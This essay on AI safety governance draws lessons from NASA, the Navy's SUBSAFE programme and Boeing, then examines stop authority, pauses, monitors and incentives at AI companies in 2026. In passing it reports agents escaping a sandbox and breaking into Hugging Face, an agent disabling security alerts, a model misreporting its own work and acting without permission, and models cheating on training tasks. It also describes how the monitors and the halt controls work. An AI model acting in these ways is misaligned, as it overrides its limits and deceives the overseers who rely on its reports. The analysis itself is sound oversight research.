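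The board wanted a technical authority, separate from both the programme and the safety office, that would be responsible for the engineering requirements. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly even though something doesn't meet a requirement. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

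Waivers mattered because the programme had so many. NASA tracked 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. A programme that can waive its own requirements will tend to do so when it is behind schedule.

NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and made individual specialists responsible for particular subjects. A later administrator, Michael Griffin, moved most of this authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centers. NASA's rules now provide for separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which are not funded by the programmes they oversee.

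In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought foam might again come off the tank. Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. It is debatable whether Griffin was right to take the risk, but he heard the objection before the launch from people whose job was to raise it, whereas the official who approved the Challenger launch in 1986 had not heard the engineers' objection.

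The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without another loss. Two of the first 113 flights had been lost, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two times in three. So the record is only weak evidence that the reform worked.

### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The USS Thresher, the first submarine of its class, sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last period in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

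Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy does not know the exact cause, but thinks a joint then failed, the engine room flooded, and the spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. It thinks ice then blocked the air pipes that the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks. The inspectors had found a serious problem in time, but no rule required anyone to act on it before the ship sailed.

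The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Sullivan, who was in charge of its technical requirements, described three authorities. The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the requirements and approves any departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who works under it. When the programme manager presents a submarine for certification, the other two must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until they have resolved a problem.

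A senior official then certifies the submarine from records, such as signed weld forms and test results, which the Navy keeps for the life of the ship. "Without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification," Sullivan said, and he added that it doesn't matter how good the work was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document the work and restore it to its certified condition. This rule would have caught the kind of small, unreported change that Google DeepMind made to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release.

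SUBSAFE covers only flooding and a submarine's ability to recover from it. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope lets engineers list every part that keeps the water out and apply strict rules to those parts alone.

Auditors examine both individual submarines and the organisations that work on them, including the Navy's own headquarters. Inspections have exposed weaknesses in the programme itself several times. Lloyd (2006) told NASA managers in *SUBSAFE* that the Navy considered letting the USS Queenfish operate for an extra year before its overhaul in 1969, and that the inspection results were surprisingly poor. The Navy then introduced regular inspections between overhauls. In the mid-1980s, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that some were treating requirements as goals.

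The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. SUBSAFE's record in its first two decades therefore cannot be evidence for having a separate safety office, though it may be evidence for strict requirements and good records. The office also sits inside the directorate for undersea warfare, whose head certifies submarines after major overhauls, so it is independent of the programme manager but not of everyone with an interest in getting submarines back to sea.

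SUBSAFE still has an impressive record. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, repeated in April that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

The comparison with 1915 is a little unfair, because early submarines were much more dangerous. Lloyd's list includes only three losses between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. But even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and training must account for part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

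An independent team that only reads other people's test records can miss false results, so it should repeat some of the tests itself. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry that supplied castings for submarine hulls, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength test results for decades. The Navy's auditors had signed paperwork to review, but some of the numbers on it were false.

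Certification also takes time. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Navy's attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days over ten years to maintenance delays and idle time. Some sat at the pier because they were no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard could take them. Most of the delay may have nothing to do with SUBSAFE, but a strict certification process needs enough staff to handle the work, or people will start looking for ways around it. The Navy's own overseers also get outside scrutiny from the Pentagon's inspector general, which evaluated their quality assurance of SUBSAFE maintenance on three Virginia-class submarines (DoW OIG, 2026).

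The Columbia board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks whether the Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets, although the two groups included different rockets and served different customers. Ray Johnson, who represented the corporation at a congressional hearing, stressed a balance between independence and collaboration, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. His staff were completely separate from the programmes they oversaw, but worked closely with the Air Force office and shared its goals.

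### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design. It has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed them itself. The FAA then oversaw how Boeing supervised about 1,500 engineers, whom Boeing also paid.

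Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing was under strong commercial pressure to avoid changes that would require pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software, as a minor addition to an existing system.

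Some of the engineers acting for the FAA had raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and MCAS activating repeatedly, but they did not pass these on to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These engineers knew more about the aircraft than NASA's headquarters safety office knew about the shuttle, but it was harder for them to report what they knew.

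The Democratic majority on the House committee concluded that delegation created inherent conflicts of interest. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective part of certification. It would be very expensive for the FAA to hire all the expertise it needs, and government engineers who no longer design aircraft might fall behind those who do. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had in some cases sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so moving all the work to the FAA would not have removed the pressure.

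In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the choice of these engineers and made it illegal to interfere with their work. It also ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the engineers' management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and about who would be laid off first. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

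Outside assessors working inside an AI company could face similar pressure if the company can end their contract or decide what they see next. Judging their independence requires knowing who decides their pay and what happened to the last person who delayed something, as well as who signs their reports.

### Can good organisation prevent these accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technical systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. He began the book after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. A system is tightly coupled when one failure quickly causes another, leaving little time to intervene.

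His reason was partly organisational. When parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways, people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and practised responses. He thought an organisation could not do both well. More safeguards might not help either, because they add interactions. Challenger's leak check, for example, damaged the seal it tested.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. On the carriers, officers gave the orders during routine periods. When things got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This suggested that an organisation could be both centralised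 and decentralised after all. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, emphasised habits such as worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, and deferring to expertise over rank.

This dispute is hard to settle with case studies. If an organisation with a good reputation has an accident, a high-reliability researcher can say that its habits had slipped. If a dangerous system runs safely for decades, Perrow's supporters can say that it was less tightly coupled than it looked, or has been lucky. The Columbia board used both theories, taking its picture of a good safety culture from the high-reliability researchers and, from Perrow's side, the warning that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice.

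Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who also advised the board, thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air. The legs and the software each worked as designed. Something similar happened at OpenAI, when an agent told not to send Slack messages disabled security alerts that went out over Slack.

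Leveson also objects that high-reliability researchers studied systems whose designs people already understood well, and that Perrow was too quick to give up on engineering. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, an MIT critique that draws on her work, argues for eliminating hazards or making them much less likely by means other than redundancy. For example, making two plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect them wrongly is better than adding an inspector to check the connections.

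These views lead to different safety teams. Someone persuaded by Perrow would want fewer interacting checks, more time between a warning and its consequences, and a real option not to run the system at all. Someone who follows La Porte, Roberts and Weick would spend more on experienced staff and rehearsals, and make sure that junior evaluators aren't penalized for stopping a run by mistake. Under Leveson's approach, safety engineers would join the design work from the start, and someone would be responsible for dangers that arise from how the parts interact.

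For frontier models, Leveson's advice seems the easiest to act on, since many of the known incidents involved interactions that someone could have looked for in advance. But following it moves safety staff closer to the designers, and the Boeing case shows why that can be risky. A company can reduce that risk by having safety engineers sit with the designers while someone outside the design team decides their pay.

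### How far the comparison holds

A submarine's safety requirements work because engineers understand water pressure, know which parts hold it back and can specify how strong each part has to be. Nobody can do this for a frontier model's honesty, because nobody knows which of the model's weights are responsible for it. The Navy has also used the same basic safety manual since 1974, while AI companies may replace their models several times a year. Finally, a model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a weld.

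The accidents resemble the situation of AI companies more closely than the remedies do, though. The Columbia board criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. The Rogers Commission found that several safety offices had lost staff or been reorganised after NASA declared the shuttle operational, just as the growing number of flights was producing more anomalies. Thresher was also a new design. In both cases, NASA and the Navy were still learning about their own machines, as AI companies are. SUBSAFE succeeded with submarines that the Navy came to understand much better.

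Another problem is that investigators look closely at organisations that have just had an accident. They might also find weak safety offices in many organisations that haven't had one. The best evidence that dependence does harm is therefore the detail of what happened, such as the failure to invite safety staff to the Challenger teleconference, rather than the fact that both NASA and Boeing had dependent checkers.

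| Practice | Does it need a stable design and written requirements? | Use for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Paying checkers from a separate budget | No | Applies directly, including to pay and promotion |
| Giving checkers their own data and analysts | No | Applies directly, but costs staff and computing time |
| Making the programme prove that it is safe | Partly | Works for a stated use, but nobody can rule out every danger |
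| Giving waivers to a separate authority | Partly | Works wherever the company has a definite rule |
| Certifying from signed records | Mostly | Works for containment better than for a model's motives |
| Auditing compliance with requirements | Mostly | Can show that staff followed a rule, not that it was the right one |

Containment is the best place to imitate SUBSAFE. A company can list the network routes, passwords and machines available in a test, and require a signed record that someone tried each route and found it closed. The statement in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that there was no internet access was mistaken, and under this rule it would not have counted as evidence. Anyone who later changed the test environment would have to check and sign again.

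Companies can't write such a list for deception or hidden goals, but a technical authority could still be useful. Before each major test, it could record what the developers expect to happen, which doesn't require a complete theory of how the model works. Afterwards, it could decide whether a surprising result counts as an anomaly. The Columbia board wanted to take that decision away from the shuttle programme, which had classified foam strikes as routine.

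A company with ten safety staff can't set up three authorities, but without hiring anyone, it can move decisions about the safety staff's pay to someone who is not responsible for the release date.

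## Deciding who can stop a training run or a release

Protecting safety staff's pay makes it easier for them to object to a release, but an objection achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt or delay a training run or a release. Finding out who has it in a company means asking who prepares the evidence, who recommends, who decides, who can overrule the decision and what the board sees.

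OpenAI is a useful case study because it has described who should be able to block a training run, and it stopped or delayed its own work several times in 2026.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Releases and training runs go through different people. At OpenAI, the evidence for a release comes from threat models and from tests of capabilities and safeguards. In December 2025, the head of preparedness, who worked within the Safety Systems organisation, was responsible for much of this work, according to a job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, makes a recommendation, sometimes with help from outside experts. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

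That committee has gained power since OpenAI created it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported in May 2024 that Sam Altman was one of its leaders and that its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Four months later OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include Altman. The new committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, who ran Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

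In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, so these arrangements may change. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. That wording doesn't commit the company to showing either body any particular decision. If managers choose what the advisory group sees, they could leave out a difficult case when a release is late.

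In September 2026, OpenAI proposed firmer rules for training runs. Several senior managers would review the safety case for a run, and any one of them could veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists them as the research lead or research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run would also hold them accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident. OpenAI said it had begun implementing these recommendations.

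| Decision | Who prepares the evidence | Who reviews it | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Managers in charge of the run, who answer for its safety case | Research lead or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist | The same managers, each with a veto | No veto in the proposal |
| Pause after an urgent alert | Automated monitors | Safety, security and research staff | The same staff, within 30 minutes | None described |
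| Release a model | Safety staff and outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A committee oversees releases and can delay them |
| Change the governance framework | Safety, security, legal and executive leaders may propose changes | Legal department | No final approver named | A committee sees material changes |

A company can also avoid a stop by changing the rule that requires one, so it matters who controls the rules. Anthropic, for example, changed its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight" to its board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU, but does not say that either has to approve them. It promises to publish such changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

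### Should safety staff work for the head of research?

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She took a new post as vice-president of research and safety, according to Stan. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

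There are good reasons to put safety evaluators in the same organisation as research staff. If evaluators find that a model cheats on its training tasks, research staff have to change the tasks or the graders, because they control both. An evaluator in the same organisation can ask for the change before the next run begins, whereas one in a separate department may not hear about the run until its tasks are set. Safety researchers in the same organisation can also get checkpoints and training records without negotiating for them.

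Shared tools are another advantage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A vice-president in charge of both research and safety can decide to allocate that much, while a separate head of safety would have to persuade the researchers to give it up.

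The disadvantage is that research and safety then share a boss, and probably some targets. If Jain wanted to delay a model that Glaese's researchers had promised for next month, Glaese would be responsible for both sides of the argument, and she might settle it with a compromise that nobody above her hears about. A head of safety who reported to the chief executive could raise the disagreement there without bypassing a manager.

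People who doubt that OpenAI protects its safety teams can point to earlier closures. The Superalignment team, which worked on future systems more capable than people, effectively dissolved in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that he had reached a "breaking point" with OpenAI's leadership over the company's priorities. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people, closed that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI later disbanded its mission alignment team.

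These closures don't show which reporting line is better, though. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as one of Superalignment's leaders, so the team had about the most senior support in research it could have had, but it still did not continue after he left.

Protecting dissent takes more than a formal reporting structure. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He said that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem went deeper than specific rules, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His resignation drew attention to his objections, but he won't be at OpenAI for its next launch. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California also criticises the company's culture, alleging that it puts growth and rapid development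 before safety, according to ITPro. A court has yet to test that claim.

OpenAI's September guidelines allow for dissent before a run by including pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This is an easy way to hear from junior staff, who may know about a weak test that their managers have forgotten. It will work less well if the person running the exercise also decides whether junior staff are promoted.

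It is probably best to keep most safety staff inside research but give the safety veto to someone outside it. At OpenAI, for example, the teams could stay under Glaese while the head of safety reported to the chief executive. The head of safety would also need a few analysts and direct access to the monitoring records. Otherwise they would be like NASA's headquarters safety office, which could refuse to sign a launch certificate but lacked the engineers to justify refusing.

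### The stops of 2026

OpenAI halted some uses of its models in July 2026 after failures that its safeguards had missed. When its agents broke into Hugging Face, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused employees' access to a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

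In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. Altman said the company had promised to step in when capabilities began to outpace its ability to make models safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In its own account, OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause or whether anyone argued against it.

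OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either.

A general stop can also delay safety work, because researchers need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI dealt with this by reviewing the halted jobs one at a time and moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Other companies should do the same, because a company that restarts its most profitable work first could end up with less safety research than before the stop.

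The September pause began with an alert. OpenAI's monitors flagged the training run within 15 minutes of its model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. It is less clear who extended the stop from that run to the training of OpenAI's most capable models. The company resumed training eleven days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet. It later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet, again without saying by how much.

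OpenAI also tested its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after learning how that attack worked, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

At the end of September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, in an article quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's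 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Jain explained the decision publicly, but the reports don't establish that she made it. It is also hard to judge how much the decision set OpenAI back. The company gave up a release less than a month after the previous one, but it planned to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. Altman treated the decision as a normal part of developing products. A model that lies about its work would annoy customers as well as worry safety staff, so there were both commercial and safety reasons not to release it.

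Anthropic paused some of its training environments in 2026 as well. It also delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch. If that is right, the delay is a rarer kind of stop than OpenAI's pauses, which mostly followed a problem. In its statement, Anthropic didn't explain what evidence persuaded it to wait.

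In these cases, companies stopped even though it set them back. But none of the accounts describes a safety leader wanting to stop something that the research leaders wanted to continue, so they don't show whether the safety leader could stop it. The leaders may have agreed each time or argued in private. Some employees do disagree with their companies' direction. Axios reported in November that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their most capable internal models could be released safely, and some wondered whether to keep training stronger ones, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

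Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the September decision a good one in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also said the leading companies were racing each other, and questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh the risks as it would want when a competitor was close behind. If an internal auditor found a record of a safety veto that held despite opposition from research leaders, it would be better evidence on that question than any announced pause.

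### One veto or several

Giving several people a veto makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead, but how much less depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss one dangerous run in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same dangerous run less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all rely on one flawed test, they may all miss it one time in five, in which case three vetoes give no more protection than one.

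Giving more reviewers a veto also causes more unnecessary stops. If each of three reviewers would wrongly block one safe run in twenty, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block about one safe run in seven (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). This is tolerable if the company can restart quickly, but a company that loses weeks each time will be tempted to choose reviewers who rarely object.

OpenAI's three vetoes are not fully independent. Two belong to research leaders, and since the July merger the head of safety has reported to the vice-president of research and safety, who might hold one of those two. In the Navy's submarine programme, any of three authorities can also stop a certification, but they have different responsibilities, and only one has to deliver a submarine on time.

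Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Technical staff seem the more useful addition for training runs, because they may know of problems that haven't reached their managers. Board members meet too rarely to follow a run closely, and would depend on what executives tell them. They are better placed to delay a release, when there is usually time to read the evidence and ask for more.

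If a company trusts only one safety leader, it would do better to give that person a veto, a separate source of evidence and secure pay than to share the veto among several colleagues who all want the run to finish.

### Who has to prove what

During Columbia's last flight, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts correctly puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alert was false.

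OpenAI is similarly cautious about capabilities. It has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such a rule is easier to apply to what a model can do than to how it will behave. Tests can show that a model is fairly unlikely to be able to help a novice build a weapon, but they can't prove that it will never deceive anyone, however many honest answers it gives.

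In December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. They wanted the criteria for the first level to focus on monitorability. InfoCom reported that they left open who would enforce the requirement. Until someone does, each company will decide whether its own safeguards are adequate.

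Sean Heelan, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, thought OpenAI wrongly assumed that reinforcement learning must happen and then tried to minimise incidents. He thought the company should first have to guarantee that training would not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that if this made training harder, that was the company's problem.

A complete guarantee is impossible, but Heelan's standard is reasonable for containment. A company can refuse to start a run until it has a signed record, like the Navy's, that every route out is closed. For a model's honesty, the developers could decide before a run what rate of deception would make them stop. OpenAI used a simpler test when it compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, but that test would not stop standards from slipping a little with each model, as NASA's did with the O-rings.

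### How long a stop lasts and who may lift it

A stop that takes effect slowly may come too late. In August, OpenAI described a process in which it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to decide, so a model could have carried on for about an hour.

OpenAI has since built a faster control, called Control Room. Every research job gets its own identifier, and the software that runs a model must request permission from Control Room before producing a response. If someone has halted the job, the request fails. A monitor can also halt the job without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A halt can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software stores permissions for a short time. Control Room only works for jobs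 that go through it, so OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside it.

Its September guidelines also recommend pausing a job automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, which covers alerts that arrive while everyone is asleep. However, a tired engineer could acknowledge an alert without resolving it and let the run continue. It would be safer to keep the job paused until someone records a decision and a reason.

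Many people should be able to order a short stop of a single job, because little is lost if the alarm is false. An unnecessary one-hour halt wastes an hour of computing, while a two-week halt of all frontier training may lose a company its lead. So a junior evaluator could be allowed to stop one job for a day, with senior managers deciding whether to extend the stop or widen it to other runs. If they don't decide in time, the job should stay stopped, since otherwise it could restart just because they were too busy to review it.

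Lifting a stop should be harder than starting one, and the person who lifts it shouldn't be the one whose deadline it threatens. It also helps to say at the start what has to change before work resumes. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to decide how much confidence was enough. Cutting the models off from the internet was a much more definite condition, because someone else can check it.

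Outsiders could do some of that checking. METR has agreed to assess alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's account of the agreement doesn't mention METR having a vote on whether that run continues. Even if an assessor has no vote, a company could promise not to restart a run after a serious incident until the assessor has confirmed that the repair worked.

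The damage may also have spread beyond the run that was stopped. AI companies use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a model that has learned to cheat could teach other models to cheat too. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to record every such use so they can remove the effects if they later find that a model was misaligned. Before lifting a stop, someone should go through those records and decide which other runs need to stop.

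## Measuring each team's work and the protection it adds

Whoever decides whether to lift a stop relies largely on the specialist teams' figures, such as the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught. Managers often use the same figures to decide promotions and budgets, so teams have a reason to improve them even when that does little for safety. Even if every team improves its figure honestly, all the checks may still miss the same dangerous case.

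### How a reward for one task takes effort from another

Many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure part of the work and pay for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model of a worker who has two tasks. The employer can measure the results of one task, with some error, but not the results of the other. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate multiplied by the measured result. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort across the two tasks. People will work up to a certain point without a bonus, but beyond it each extra hour is more tiring than the one before.

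Suppose an evaluation team has ten staff-weeks before a release, and its staff will work all ten for their salaries. They can run known tests, which their managers score, or search for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can score the searching, because a week that finds nothing may still have been well spent. The company needs both, so suppose the team's work is worth the weeks of testing multiplied by the weeks of searching. On a fixed salary, the staff don't mind how they divide their time, so their manager can ask for five weeks of each, and the work is worth 5 × 5 = 25.

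Now the company adds a bonus of 2 for each week of testing. Only testing pays extra, so the staff do nothing but test, and they work longer. If the burden of overtime, in the same units as the bonus, is half the square of the extra weeks, they stop after two extra weeks because the burden of working any longer would exceed the extra bonus. The company gets twelve weeks of work instead of ten, but the value of that work is 12 × 0 = 0.

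In this version of the model, even a tiny bonus ends the searching, and Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best bonus is zero. This result depends on extreme assumptions. In practice, known tests are worth something even if nobody searches for new failures, and most people who choose safety work care about finding them. Suppose the first week of searching gives a team as much satisfaction as 5 units of pay, and each further week gives one unit less. With a bonus of 1 for each week of testing, the team would still search for four weeks. A bonus of 3 would cut this to two weeks, and a bonus of 5 would end it. So a company with devoted staff can probably offer small rewards for measurable work, but large ones are still dangerous. Promotion or a bigger computing budget can have the same effect as money.

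The economists also worked out the best bonus when one task doesn't simply replace the other. It depends on the value of a little more measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work this displaces. The bonus should be higher if the tasks help each other. For example, an evaluator who reads transcripts while running known tests may notice a failure that no test covers. A company can encourage this by asking evaluators to read some transcripts as well as the scores.

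When the tasks do compete, it is better in the model to give the easily measured ones to some people and the rest to others. A company could judge one group of engineers on how quickly and accurately they run known tests, and pay a separate group a fixed salary to look for new failures. A company with too few people for two groups could instead limit the measured task, perhaps by ignoring test results after the sixth week. Time spent helping other teams needs similar protection. If evaluators get credit for running their own tests but not for explaining a strange result to the monitoring team, they will spend less time explaining it.

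Much of the evidence for the model comes from sales and franchising, which are very different from safety research. Schools are a closer comparison because teachers, like safety researchers, have duties that nobody can measure well. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her performance rating.

Other writers reached similar conclusions without the mathematics. In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the same year that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example,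 the success rate of jailbreaks is informative while the safeguards haven't been trained on the attacks. If the misuse team trains its classifier on those same attacks, the rate will fall much further than the risk.

### Calculating how often every check fails

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same case 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose 1 percent of cases defeat all three for one shared reason. For instance, the grader, the monitor and the auditor may all be copies of one AI model, which accepts the same false excuse each time. This is a common-cause failure, and the formula for the joint miss rate has to include it:

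joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here c is the share of cases that every check misses for the shared reason, and each q is one check's miss rate on the remaining cases. A check that misses 10 percent of all cases, including the shared 1 percent, misses about 9.1 percent of the others. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.07 percent, nearly eleven times the rate if misses were unrelated.

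The table shows what different improvements would achieve. All figures are illustrative, and each row from the third onwards is the second row with one change.

| Situation | Cases that get past every check, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Three checks with unrelated misses | 100 |
| Three checks with a 1 percent shared cause | 1,074 |
| One team halves its own miss rate to 5 percent | 1,033 |
| All three teams halve their miss rates | 1,007 |
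| The company adds a fourth check with the same blind spot | 1,007 |
| The company halves the shared cause | 575 |
| The company adds a check that misses half of all cases, but for unrelated reasons | 537 |

A team that halves its own miss rate does very well on its local measure, but the joint miss rate only falls to about 1.03 percent. Halving the shared cause would lower the joint miss rate to about 0.57 percent, but each team's own miss rate would barely change, falling from 10 to about 9.5 percent. A company that looks only at local measures could therefore give its largest bonus for one of the least useful changes in the table.

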